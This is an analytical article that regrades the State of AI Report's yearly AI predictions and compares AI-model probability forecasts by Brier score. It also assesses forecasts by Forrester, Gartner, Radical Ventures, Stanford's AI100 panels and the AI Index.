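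- A major research institution would stop publishing key work because of geopolitical concerns (2018). The team cites OpenAI, which held back its GPT-2 model, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which made its research private by default. Both were worried mainly about dangerous uses of AI, not rivalry between states.
- Frontier labs would change how they collect data once copyright cases began reaching trial (2024). Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors came before a trial and mostly paid for past conduct. OpenAI's paid content deals were not new either: the team had already credited one, with Shutterstock, in 2023.
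- A major lab would lean back into releasing its best models openly to win over the US administration (2025). The team cites models from Poolside and NVIDIA and a promise from the start-up Reflection. None of these is clearly a major lab returning to openness, and the team offers no evidence of the motive.

Other hits depend on definitions, such as whether Anthropic counts as a "dedicated AI alignment organisation" or Shutterstock as a site for user-generated content. Those grades are reasonable enough to keep.

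Some partials also look generous. In 2023 Benaich predicted that a generative AI company would be investigated over misuse in the 2024 US election, and the team gave the prediction a partial, writing "Not yet, but there's still time." The team also gave a partial to the 2024 prediction that a foreign state would invest at least $10 billion in a leading American lab and set off a national security review, despite finding neither the investment nor the review. Two partials from the 2025 set conflict with standards the team had published before grading them.

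### Which grades look too harsh?

The clearest candidate for a different grade is the 2023 prediction that financial institutions would launch funds lending against AI chips, replacing venture capital as a source of money for computing power. The team graded it a miss a year later, saying it had yet to see "anyone go down the debt route". But CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, had borrowed $2.3 billion against its NVIDIA chips in August 2023, two months before the prediction. In May 2024 it arranged another $7.5 billion from lenders led by Blackstone and Magnetar. These loans came from existing investment firms, not newly launched funds, so a partial is the safest grade. A lenient grader could call it a hit, because the prediction was about lenders financing chips and they were doing so on a large scale.

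Three predictions graded as partial could equally count as hits. In 2022 Benaich and Hogarth predicted that NVIDIA would announce a strategic relationship with an organisation working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The team gave this a partial because NVIDIA had backed several such organisations instead of one, which seems a strange reason to deduct credit. In 2023 Benaich predicted that technology companies would start going public again, with at least one major listing by an AI-focused company. The team mentions only that the chip company Cerebras had filed to list its shares, and overlooks Tempus AI, a medical data company that went public in June 2024 at a value of about $6 billion. For the 2018 prediction that deep learning would remain dominant, the team's reason was "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this". That is a fair complaint about the wording, but the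 "yes" suggests the team thought the prediction came true.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at the University of Cambridge, praised the team for grading its 2024 predictions harshly. He thought several of the failures were borderline and would not have objected to a score of seven or eight out of ten. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, called the grading tough but fair. He agreed that the team could have got away with claiming seven, but said he would have marked it down for that.

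The strongest example of the team grading itself too harshly is the prediction that the European Union would apply its AI Act more softly than expected. The European Commission did phase in obligations and rely first on a voluntary code, but the team graded the prediction only "partial". The prediction about Apple's research also deserves better than a "miss". AI on personal devices advanced, mostly through other companies' work, and the team lists "the right trend through the wrong actor" as an example of a "partial".

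But the 2024 set also includes two predictions generously graded as hits, on Formula Bot and data collection. If a grader lowers those and raises the AI Act prediction to a hit, the set has four hits instead of five. Ó hÉigeartaigh was commenting on the failures, which the team did grade strictly, but it graded the borderline successes in its own favor.

### What hit rate does regrading give?

A lenient grader could also raise two partial grades from 2025. The November results made it easier to defend the prediction that opposition to data centers would sway elections. The other prediction was that AI agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish. Three groups reported discoveries, but the team gave a partial grade because researchers did not broadly agree that they were significant. The prediction did not require such agreement. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich,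 2026), the launch page for the latest edition, also cites four open mathematical problems that AI solved autonomously.

| Grading | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict hit rate | Half-credit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |
| Generous grades lowered | 23 | 16 | 30 | 33% | 45% |
| Harsh grades raised | 40 | 8 | 21 | 58% | 64% |
| Both changes | 30 | 11 | 28 | 43% | 51% |

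The second row lowers seven hits to partials, three hits to misses (the song, the app and a chip-company prediction whose wording changed) and four partials to misses. The third row raises seven grades to hits and the Apple prediction from a miss to a partial. A different grader would disagree with some of these choices, but 33% and 58% are reasonable limits. Ten of the 13 partials move up or down, so the half-credit rate depends heavily on the grader.

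Regrading also makes the poor result for 2025 look less exceptional. By the team's grades, the strict hit rate fell from 53% for the first seven editions to 20% for the eighth. With both sets of changes, it fell from 46% to 30%. Stricter grading seems to explain part of the original drop. In 2022 the team counted "progress in this direction" as a hit, but in 2026 it gave only a partial grade to predictions that had come at least as close.

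### Have the wording and the grades stayed the same?

The State of AI Report team says it never edits a prediction's wording after publication or quietly revises a verdict, but the wording of at least one prediction changed. In 2023 Benaich predicted that a large AI company would buy a company that makes chips for inference, the running of AI models after training. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the question *Will a large AI company (e.g. OpenAI) acquire an inference-focused AI chip* preserves the wording "acquires an inference-focused AI chip company". When the team graded the prediction in 2024, the text had become "acquires or builds".

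The change turned a miss into a hit, because none of the team's evidence was an acquisition. The evidence was that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly raising money for such a venture and that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were developing their own chips. Google had been making its own AI chips since 2015, so the added words also described something that had been happening for years. People who bet against an acquisition on Manifold could lose even if they were right, because the question would be resolved by the team's grade.

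The scorecard discloses the change in a bracketed note, but it prints the broader text as the prediction, while the page for the 2023 edition, State of AI Report (2023), describes its archive as keeping "the original wording". Other differences are harmless. For example, one prediction gave "DBRX", an AI model, as an example of a company that might go public, and the scorecard now names its maker, Databricks.

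The prediction about President Trump's executive order has circulated in at least three versions, each with different conditions for coming true. Mowshowitz listed it as Trump issuing "an unconstitutional executive order" to ban state AI laws, which leaves open who decides whether the order is unconstitutional. On the scorecard, it is an order "found unconstitutional by SCOTUS", which requires a US Supreme Court ruling. At the launch, Air Street Press (2025) shortened it to "Trump bans state AI laws", which requires only a ban.

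The team probably did not add the Supreme Court condition later to suit events. *Summary of Current AI Status in 2025 and Predictions for 2026* (2025), a blog post published three days after the launch, already mentions a possible Supreme Court ruling. Trump did not sign the order until December 11, 2025. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the order was meant to limit state regulation, but many AI rules were still due to take effect the next month.

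The partial grade is harder to defend than the prediction's wording. The State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* set out the grading standard in advance. The prediction would be a hit if the Supreme Court ruled against the order or its main applications, and injunctions from lower courts might justify a partial. If the government's lawsuits succeeded or did not reach the Supreme Court in time, "the miss is ours". In October 2026 the team found no such Supreme Court ruling but gave a partial anyway, without citing any lower-court injunction.

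A similar problem affects the prediction that an AI-driven cyberattack would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. The State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* says that a scheduled debate "does not clear the bar" and notes that the UN Security Council had already held such a debate in September 2025, before the prediction came out. The "partial" grade rests on the Council taking up AI risks again in September 2026, but a repeat of an event from before the prediction is weak evidence that the prediction was half right.

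Two grades from the 2024 set may also have changed. In October 2025, Mowshowitz recorded the predictions about the EU's AI Act and foreign investment as failures, but the scorecard now lists them as partials. Air Street Press's announced score of "5/10" fits either version because it counts only full hits. Mowshowitz may have been writing "no" for anything short of a hit. By July 2026, Air Street Capital was counting both among its eight partials for the first seven editions. Counting them as misses would lower the overall half-credit rate from 57% to 56% and leave the strict rate unchanged.

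### How hard were the predictions?

The team says most of its predictions concern unusual events, and most do, but at least five predicted that things would largely stay as they were: deep learning would remain dominant, self-driving cars would stay in development, NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of Arm, global AI governance would make little progress, and NVIDIA's challengers would fail to weaken its position. Four of these were hits and one was a partial. Without these five, the strict hit rate is 29 out of 64, or 45%.

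Predictions of a "breakthrough" are also easier to get right than they look, because the grader decides what counts as one. The team made six such predictions about particular labs or places, and four were hits. One of the hits was a Chinese "research breakthrough", based on a competition win and a fast training run.

The team considers its 2024 prediction that an open model would surpass OpenAI's o1 its most difficult success, but Mowshowitz thought it was easy as worded. He called the 2025 predictions aggressive and said that five hits out of ten would deserve credit. Only two came true, which fits his view that the set was aggressive.

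Mowshowitz also published probabilities from two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5-Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, for all ten predictions in the 2025 set. These probabilities show how hard the predictions looked before anyone knew the results.

| 2025 prediction, shortened | GPT-5-Pro | Claude Sonnet | Team's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents make over 5% of a major retailer's online sales, and agent advertising reaches $5 billion | 18% | 8% | Miss |
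| A major lab returns to open models to please the US administration | 22% | 25% | Hit |
| AI agents make a meaningful scientific discovery | 36% | 15% | Partial |
| A cyberattack triggers a NATO or UN emergency debate | 25% | 12% | Partial |
| A game generated in real time is the most watched on Twitch | 14% | 3% | Miss |
| "AI neutrality" becomes a foreign policy doctrine | 25% | 20% | Miss |
| A film made with AI wins praise and sparks a backlash | 68% | 55% | Partial |
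| A Chinese lab leads a major ranking | 74% | 60% | Hit |
| Opposition to data centers sways elections | 23% | 18% | Partial |
| Trump issues an unconstitutional order against state AI laws | 35% | 35% | Partial |

The probabilities add up to 3.4 expected hits for GPT-5-Pro and 2.5 for Claude Sonnet. The team's earlier strict rate of 53% would have implied about five. Only two of the ten predictions came true, which fits the models' view of the set as difficult. If Benaich had information the models lacked, his predictions should have come true more often than their probabilities implied. Two hits give no sign of that, though ten predictions are far too few to rule it out.

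The Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, requires each outcome to be 0 or 1, and partials don't fit. If partials count as 0, the squared gaps add up to 1.620 for GPT-5-Pro and 1.264 for Claude Sonnet:

GPT-5-Pro: 1.620 ÷ 10 ≈ 0.162

Claude Sonnet: 1.264 ÷ 10 ≈ 0.126

Lower scores are better, so Claude Sonnet had the best score. Answering 20% to every question would have scored 0.160, about the same as GPT-5-Pro. That is a demanding comparison because 20% was the exact share of hits, which nobody knew in advance. Answering 53% every time, based on the team's past record, would have scored about 0.27, worse than answering 50%.

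If partials count as 0.5, the order reverses:

GPT-5-Pro: 1.000 ÷ 10 ≈ 0.100

Claude Sonnet: 1.164 ÷ 10 ≈ 0.116

If a forecaster gave probability p to a prediction that was graded partial, the penalty is p² when the partial counts as 0 and (p − 0.5)² when it counts as 0.5. Half credit therefore lowers the penalty when p is above 0.25. On the five partials, GPT-5-Pro averaged 37% and Claude Sonnet 27%, so half credit helped GPT-5-Pro much more. Counting partials as 0 is better here because the question was whether the whole prediction would come true.

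A further problem with the tenth question is that both models probably gave their 35% to the looser wording, since a Supreme Court ruling within a year would have been far less likely. Leaving the question out does not change which model wins under either method, because both gave it the same probability.

One doubtful grade affects the scores more than the choice of model does. Both models gave the open-model prediction a low probability, but it was graded a hit, so it accounts for more than a third of each model's total when partials count as 0. If it were regraded as a partial, the scores would improve to 0.106 for GPT-5-Pro and 0.076 for Claude Sonnet.

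### How much do compound predictions cost?

At least seven of the ten predictions from 2025 required several conditions to hold at once. Only one of the seven, the disputed one about open models, was a hit. If the team had tested only the first half of each, the predictions about the order against state AI laws and the wave of opposition to data centers would probably have been hits too, raising the year's total from two to four.

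The prediction about Trump's order depended on three uncertain steps. Suppose that in October 2025 there was a 50% chance of an order, a 5% chance that a challenge to it would reach the Supreme Court within the year, and a 60% chance that the Court would then strike it down. The prediction would have had a 1.5% chance of coming true (0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6). These figures are illustrative, but the second has to be small because cases usually spend years in lower courts. The team wrote that it knew this when it made the prediction. After Trump signed the order, traders on Manifold at one point gave *SOAI#10*, which uses the looser wording, an 82% chance.

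Requiring one event to cause another can reduce a prediction's chance of coming true just as much. The UN prediction needed a cyberattack, an emergency debate, and a causal link between them. As Mowshowitz pointed out, it would have failed if something else had prompted the first such debate. Adding a condition reduces the chance less when the conditions tend to come true together. He thought this applied to the shopping prediction, because a retailer that sold a lot through AI agents would also attract advertising aimed at them.

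In *State of AI Report 2025*, a web page about that edition, Benaich (2025) uses the shopping prediction to explain why the team keeps every part of the wording. He says the scorecard should test the actual claim and not "a looser thematic match". That is the right rule for grading, but publishing the parts as separate predictions would tell readers more. They could see which part failed, and a forecaster who got the main event right would receive credit for it.

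### Can anyone grade "AGI 2027"?

The last of Benaich's nine predictions for the coming year reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It has no definition of AGI, and no test or source for deciding whether the prediction came true. It is also unclear whether the deadline is October, when the team normally grades its predictions, or the end of December.

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), an article on the Korean website Prism Agenda, rates how easily an outsider could grade each of the nine predictions. Lee considers four easy, including new rules from Visa or Mastercard on purchases by AI agents, because the evidence would be public. Two are moderately hard, since a lab might never disclose the theft of its model. Two are hard because someone must decide how to measure an agent's failure rate or what it means to beat human researchers. Lee considers only "AGI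 2027" impossible to grade, because in a year some people will say AGI is here and others that it is far off, and nobody will be able to prove either side wrong.

Lee also gives reasons to leave AGI undefined. The prediction may be more of a declaration for the report's tenth anniversary than a serious measurement. Experts also disagree about what AGI means, so choosing a definition would treat that dispute as settled and largely decide the answer. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey, uses a strict definition in which AI must outperform the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median expert expected this in 2050, whereas under a loose enough definition AGI has already arrived.

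The second argument is a good reason to distrust any single date for AGI, but a weaker reason to publish a date without defining the term. The team itself writes that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast," and Benaich could have named two or three definitions and given a probability for each.

Air Street Capital defined AGI in its 2023 and 2024 editions as machines that can match, and eventually surpass, people at every economically valuable mental task. If the team adopted that definition before October 2027, the prediction would become gradable. It would also be very demanding, because it would fail if people were still better at even one of those tasks.

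## How did analyst firms, investors and Stanford's expert panels do?

Unlike Air Street Capital, analyst firms seldom grade all their predictions, and Stanford's AI100 panels have mostly made claims too vague to grade. The closest match to Air Street is another venture capital firm, Radical Ventures, where one partner publishes ten predictions a year and grades them all.

### How did Forrester grade its 2025 predictions?

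Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* (2025) lists four hits and two misses, which would be a strict hit rate of 67%. But the analyst firm describes these as only "some of" its hits and misses and doesn't explain how it chose them, so its overall rate could be much higher or lower. It also graded them before the year ended, and only one of the six predictions is directly about AI.

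That prediction was that three out of four companies building ambitious systems of AI agents on their own would fail. Forrester counts it as a hit. It cites an MIT report that 95% of organizations investing in generative AI got no return, and estimates that agents did about as badly. Neither figure separates companies that built alone from those that bought from a vendor, although Forrester calls "on their own" the key part of the prediction. If 95% of these investments fail, a 75% failure rate among companies that build alone would be better than average.

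The correct prediction that sounded boldest was that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, would double its subscribers to 6 million. It passed that number by early June 2025. But SpaceX had announced 4 million subscribers in September 2024, so a forecaster that autumn only had to expect 50% growth.

One of the wrong predictions was also ambiguous. Forrester predicted that "thirty percent more" chief information officers at large companies would take charge of their company's chief data officer. In 2024, 39% of chief data officers reported to a chief information officer. A 30% increase would bring that to 51%, and a 30-percentage-point increase to 69%. Forrester writes that it expected the total almost to double, which fits the second reading. The share fell, so the prediction was wrong on both readings, but if it had risen to 60%, the grade would have been debatable.

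Forrester's other miss was a two-part prediction that the largest cloud companies would miss their carbon goals again but improve on the year before. It found that they missed the goals and did not improve. The State of AI Report team would probably have graded that as partly correct, so Forrester was stricter here.

### Have Gartner's dated predictions come true?

Gartner, a larger competitor, often gives both a number and a year. In December 2017 it predicted that AI would eliminate 1.8 million jobs in 2020 and create 2.3 million, and that the net gain would reach two million in 2025. Both dates have passed, but nobody can say whether Gartner was right, because no statistical office counts the jobs that AI creates. Changes in total employment don't show it either. The International Labour Organization estimated that the world lost about 114 million jobs in 2020, mainly because of the pandemic,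 more than 200 times the net gain Gartner expected for that year.

In February 2018 Gartner predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would produce erroneous outcomes because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams running them. People still quote this as a finding that 85% of AI projects fail, but it was a forecast, and it was about errors caused by bias rather than project failure. A biased system can still succeed commercially, and a project can fail for other reasons, such as expense. No survey seems to have measured the share of AI projects that produced erroneous outcomes because of bias.

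Gartner did better with a later prediction. In July 2024 it said that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after the proof of concept, a small trial version, by the end of 2025. S&P Global surveyed about 1,000 professionals in 2025 and found that the average organization had scrapped 46% of its AI proofs of concept before they reached production. The survey covered all AI, not just generative AI, but 46% is far enough above 30% that the prediction was probably right.

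The prediction was also a safe bet. Gartner's own 2022 survey had found that 54% of AI projects got from pilot to production, so about 46% did not. Anyone who assumed that generative AI would do no better than earlier AI would have expected far more than 30% of projects to stop short of production.

### Do technologies follow the hype cycle?

Gartner's best-known forecasting tool is the hype cycle, a curve that it says new technologies tend to follow. Expectations rise to a peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb slowly to a plateau of productive use. Each year Gartner places dozens of technologies along the curve and estimates how many years each will take to reach the plateau. Only the estimate of years is a real prediction, because the placement is a judgement about mood and has no unit of measurement.

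Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, counted more than 200 technologies in Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. Only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, moved through the charts' stages in roughly the expected order. More than 50 appeared for only one year, though some of those may have returned under a new name. When a technology drops off the chart, there is no failed prediction to count.

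In 2024 *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of new technologies go through the whole sequence of excitement, disappointment and wide adoption, and that about six in ten of those that fell into the trough never recovered. If that is right, investors should worry more about a technology in the trough than the curve suggests. The hype cycle is a fair description of how some technologies develop, but a poor basis for predicting what will happen to any one of them.

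### How did Radical Ventures do in 2025?

Rob Toews is a partner at Radical Ventures, which invests in AI companies. At the end of 2025, he marked five of his ten predictions for the year right and five wrong (Toews, 2025, *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*). That rate is close to the State of AI Report's 48%, but ten predictions are too few to rank the two. Five right out of ten is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

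| Prediction for 2025, shortened | Toews's grade |
|---|---|
| Meta starts charging for its Llama models | Wrong |
| Researchers find and use scaling laws outside text, especially in robotics and biology | Right |
| Donald Trump and Elon Musk fall out, with meaningful consequences for AI | Right |
| Web agents go mainstream as consumer AI's next major application | Wrong |
| Several serious efforts to put AI data centers in space take shape | Right |
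| An AI system passes a Turing test for speech | Wrong |
| AI systems that build better AI systems make major progress | Right |
| Leading labs shift their focus towards applications | Right |
| Robotaxis win a double-digit share of ride-hailing in at least five US cities | Wrong |
| The first real AI safety incident occurs | Wrong |

Readers ridiculed Toews's prediction about data centers in space more than any other on the list, calling it unserious and impractical. Within a year, Google had announced a project to put its AI chips in orbit, with the first launch as early as 2027, and both SpaceX and Blue Origin were pursuing the idea. Toews was right when few people agreed with him. But he predicted only "serious efforts", and a company can meet that standard with an announcement and a budget. The prediction didn't cover whether orbital data centers make economic sense, and he concedes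 that they will take many years to reach a meaningful scale.

Toews's prediction covered activity but not results, unlike the State of AI Report team's prediction about humanoid robots. For web agents, programs that operate a browser for the user, he did predict a result, mass adoption. OpenAI launched Operator in early 2025, and Anthropic and Perplexity followed with their own products, but few people used them regularly. He would have been right if he had predicted only several serious efforts. He blames reliability, since the agents gave good demonstrations but did not work consistently enough for everyday tasks, and suggested that they might succeed in 2026. The State of AI Report team's prediction about shopping agents was graded a miss in October 2026, which suggests that only a minority of people were regularly buying things through agents by then.

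Under the State of AI Report's definitions, two of the marks would change to partial. Trump and Musk did fall out, but Toews admits that judging the consequences for AI "requires some speculation", so that part of the prediction is unproven. Robotaxis gained less market share than predicted. According to the data vendor YipitData, Waymo's share in October 2025 was 24% in San Francisco, 16% in Phoenix and 13% in Los Angeles, but only 8% in Austin and 6% in Atlanta. The result would be four hits, two partials and four misses, a success rate of 40% if only hits count and 50% if partials get half credit.

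Counting the prediction about self-improving AI as a hit is also generous. Toews's evidence is that systems from three start-ups wrote research papers that passed blind review, two of them for workshops, and that well-funded companies were forming to work on the problem. He adds that nobody had made it work yet. Readers may disagree about whether this is "major progress". The prediction was at least right about the direction, because a year later Benaich listed AI building AI first among the main stories in the 2026 State of AI Report.

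Like Benaich, Toews has money at stake. Radical led funding rounds for Nabla Bio and Yutori. Toews cites Nabla Bio's work as evidence of scaling laws in biology and calls Yutori "buzzy" in his account of web agents. He still marked the web-agent prediction wrong.

### What did Stanford's first panel expect by 2030?

The first AI100 panel had 17 members and a much longer horizon. In *Section II* of their 2016 report, Stone, Brooks and colleagues set out to "predict trends" in a typical North American city over the next fifteen years. Four of those years are left, so any assessment of their accuracy is provisional.

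The panel was most confident about transport. In *Transportation (Annotated)*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) wrote that "autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace". They expected city-dwellers to own fewer cars and live further from work, and thought the typical city of 2030 would probably have flying vehicles and personal robots. AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) goes further, describing traffic jams and parking problems becoming obsolete.

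Five years later the second panel conceded that the forecasts of rapid progress in self-driving had not come true. It said the extreme safety needed on real roads had made the problem harder and more expensive than expected. Someone grading the 2016 panel's transport forecast in 2021 would have called it a clear failure. By October 2025, Waymo had almost a quarter of San Francisco's ride-hailing market, and the forecast looked more like it had been several years early.

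The wider effects the panel predicted have not followed. The share of American households without a car has barely changed since 2016, and San Francisco still has heavy traffic. The panel had in effect predicted both a technology and a chain of social consequences that would follow from it. Some of its wording is also imprecise. A delivery drone could count as a flying vehicle, and "soon" and "commonplace" have no agreed threshold.

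The panel's predictions about health care and education were so cautious that they could hardly be wrong. AI100 said that AI applications "could improve health outcomes" for millions of people in the coming years if doctors and patients trusted them and regulators removed obstacles. The US Food and Drug Administration has since authorized more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, which shows that the technology is moving beyond research but not that patients are healthier. In education, the panel thought that AI use was likely to expand significantly if schools could combine it with face-to-face teaching. Use did expand, but largely because students took up general chatbots whether or not their schools had a plan for them.

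The 2016 panel expected AI to replace tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term, and gave taxi and truck driving as examples of jobs at risk. It was right to expect disruption, but the third panel found AI transforming quite different fields in 2026, such as mathematics and software development.

The panel's assumption that AI systems were specialized helps explain the error. In 2016 it wrote that "each application requires years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". This was accurate at the time. If it had stayed true, AI would have spread one industry at a time, starting where companies had already spent years on the problem, as they had with cars. But a single large language model could write, translate and program with little or no extra work for each task.

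### What did the second panel get right and wrong?

Peter Stone, who chaired the committee that oversees AI100, told Brown University (2021) that the 2021 report's comments on what had changed since 2016 were critical to the project. The largest correction concerned risk. The 2016 overview opened by calling frightening portrayals of AI fictional. Gillian Hadfield, a member of the 2021 panel, said in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New report from AI100 Study Panel examines biggest promises* that the first report had treated risks "only briefly". Littman, Ajunwa and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* that many concerns and harms were no longer hypothetical. The 2026 panel went further. In Smith's summary, risks once regarded as pure science fiction are now emerging. Each panel has taken the dangers more seriously than the one before. This suggests that the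 earlier panels underestimated them, although rising public concern over the same years may also have influenced the panels.

The second panel also reviewed a list of grand challenges that the computer scientist Raj Reddy drew up in the 1980s. It judged several of them fully or significantly solved, including a champion chess machine and a telephone that translates, and listed mathematical discovery among those still open. This was a fair description of 2021, but the panel did not estimate how long mathematical discovery would stay open. Within five years, its successors were describing mathematics as a field in the middle of a transformation.

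The panel's most serious omission was the arrival of chatbots. Iyad Rahwan, a member of the 2026 panel, said in an interview with Humanistischer Pressedienst, *„KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden“* ("AI has become a formative force in our world", 2026), that the 2021 report was very positive about the potential for rapid progress but failed to predict the "ChatGPT moment", when AI became a mainstream product. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, fourteen months after the report came out. GPT-3, the language model it descended from, had been available to developers since 2020, so the panel already had access to the main technology behind it.

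Rahwan attributes the misjudgement partly to the power of scaling. Researchers made a lot of progress by giving existing designs more data and computing power, which companies could buy. They had expected smarter machines to need new scientific ideas, which arrive slowly and unpredictably. Tracking spending on computing would therefore have helped forecasters more than waiting for new ideas.

### Is scaling running out of road?

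AI100 published its third report on November 10, 2026. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired the twelve-person panel. The report's first takeaway is that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is now running into shortages of data and computing power, and that the frontier is moving towards reasoning and "inference-time compute", the computing power a model uses after training.

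The panel has good reasons for this view. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for the most advanced models costs too much. Cost matters so much because error falls slowly as computing power grows. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a language model's prediction error fell roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training. Ten times as much computing power therefore lowers the error by only about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89), and a hundred times as much lowers it by about 21%. Small reductions in error have sometimes brought large new abilities, as Rahwan points out, but each one costs far more than the last.

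If "running out of road" meant that AI was about to level off, the claim was wrong. In autumn 2026, AI systems were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so progress as a whole had not stalled.

But these results are compatible with the panel's prediction, which was not that AI would level off. Systems that solve hard mathematical problems typically reason at length and try many approaches, which uses a great deal of computing power after training. Benaich had also named "booming inference" as one of the year's main developments a month earlier. This evidence supports the claim of a shift towards inference, but it doesn't show that training larger models has stopped producing gains, because a bigger model may also reason better and the leading labs rarely disclose how much of a gain comes from each source.

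Two facts count against the stronger claim that scaling is near its limit. First, the panel calls investment in AI infrastructure unprecedented in scale and speed. Companies would be unlikely to invest this much if computing power were too expensive, although they may be buying much of it for inference. Second, the shortage of data applies mainly to text. Cars and robots can keep recording new data for as long as they operate, and Toews cites Waymo's finding that self-driving models improve predictably with more data and computing power, as well as a robotics start-up's report of a similar pattern.

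The panel also expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms and smaller models. One member, Sara Hooker, co-founded a company on the view that ever-larger models are an inefficient route to better AI. She therefore has a financial interest in the argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

The panel's takeaway about the shift to reasoning is mostly accurate, but it came too late to count as a prediction. The shift was under way by the time OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, more than two years before the panel described it.

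### Which of these claims could be proved wrong?

A claim needs more than a number and a date to be gradable. Somebody also has to measure the thing it is about.

| Publisher | Claims considered | Has a deadline | Has a numerical threshold | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester | 6 reviewed predictions for 2025 | All | 4 of 6 | Some, though others depend on the firm's own surveys |
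| Gartner | 3 predictions on jobs and AI projects | All | All | Only the one on abandoned projects, and only roughly |
| Radical Ventures | 10 predictions for 2025 | All | 1 of 10 | Mostly, but often with a good deal of judgement |
| AI100, 2016 | Trends in a typical city | 2030 for most | None | Only in general direction |

Gartner's jobs forecast was the most precise of these claims but among the hardest to check. An analyst firm risks little by publishing such a figure, because clients can quote it for years and no later statistic will prove it wrong. Toews's prediction about space data centers had no number, but readers could check it by following the news.

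The 2026 panel either attached conditions to its boldest statements about the future or left them undated. Smith reports its view that, if the current pace continues, the next five years should "surprise us just as much" as the last five. A slowdown would not prove this statement wrong, because it assumes that the pace continues. Informationsdienst Wissenschaft's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026), a German press release about the study, adds that other fields whose practitioners consider them immune to AI will probably see fundamental change soon, but it names neither the fields nor a date.

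A panel that reports every five years can make specific predictions, though some caution is reasonable. The 2026 panel warns that its work "will be out of date by the time you read it". The 2016 panel could have predicted that robotaxis would hold a tenth of the ride-hailing market in five American cities by 2030. Toews made the same prediction with a one-year deadline and missed by two cities. With a 2030 deadline, the prediction would probably have been correct.

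## Were the Stanford AI Index's yearly statements about AI abilities borne out?

The Stanford AI Index has been more reliable about what AI can do than about what it can't. Six of seven headline statements about new abilities still held one or two years later, but only two of eight statements about limits did. Few of these statements are predictions, so the fairest test is whether they would have misled someone who relied on them over the next two years.

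Recent editions come out in April, but their test-score data stops weeks or months earlier, so some statements can be out of date by publication. Others are accurate when published but stop being a useful guide within the year.

### How long did the early statements last?

The first AI Index, published in November 2017, warned that an AI system could do very well at one task and fail when the task changed slightly. For example, a person who reads Chinese can usually also understand spoken Chinese and knows something about Chinese culture, but each of those tasks would need a separate AI system. The warning remained accurate for years, and in 2019 companies still mostly built separate systems for translation, speech recognition and image labelling.

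The limit lasted about five years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* lists several systems, including DeepMind's Gato, that could each handle both images and text. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* states that "the same model can address all language tasks". The AI100 panel of 2016 had made a similar assumption about specialized systems, but it was forecasting fifteen years ahead, so the assumption reduced its accuracy more.

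AI also passed human baselines slowly in those years. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, it did so in 2015 for image classification, 2017 for basic reading comprehension, 2020 for answering questions about images and 2021 for drawing inferences from text. A weakness listed in an early edition had a fair chance of still existing two editions later.

### Were gains really marginal in 2023?

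One of the main takeaways of the 2023 edition was that "year-over-year improvement on many benchmarks continues to be marginal". AIhub's *2023 AI Index Report released* (2023) repeated this claim on April 5, about three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.

The figures behind the takeaway were sound. On 16 of the 23 benchmarks Stanford HAI compared, the best score had risen by less than 5% in a year. The median gain was 4%. Accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet rose by only 0.1 percentage points, to 91.0%. Many of the tests were saturated, and Stanford HAI's interview about the finding, *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, gives this as the reason: "there just isn't really any improvement to be made".

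The choice of tests was the problem. Fourteen of the 23 tests were about images or video, and none was dedicated to programming or mathematics. Suitable tests had existed since 2021. On one, a set of competition problems called MATH, the best score rose from 6.9% in 2021 to 84.3% in 2023.

Even within the chosen set, one important number was already out of date. The 2023 edition lists 75.2% as the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, but OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March. That is a relative gain of 15%, almost four times the median gain Stanford HAI had found for the whole previous year.

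At least one reader, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, took the takeaway as a verdict on AI in general. Its *Stanford's 2023 AI Index* contrasted the takeaway with the "hoopla" over ChatGPT and called it "a more sober assessment". A client who planned on slow progress would have been poorly prepared. Stanford HAI's short summary, *2023 AI Index*, supported a better reading by adding that many traditional benchmarks no longer seemed adequate for measuring progress.

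A year later, Stanford HAI still left the question open, writing that stagnant scores indicated "either a plateau in AI capabilities or a shift among researchers" towards harder problems. The 2024 results ruled out a plateau. The best score on the hardest part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 38.8% to 87.7% in one year.

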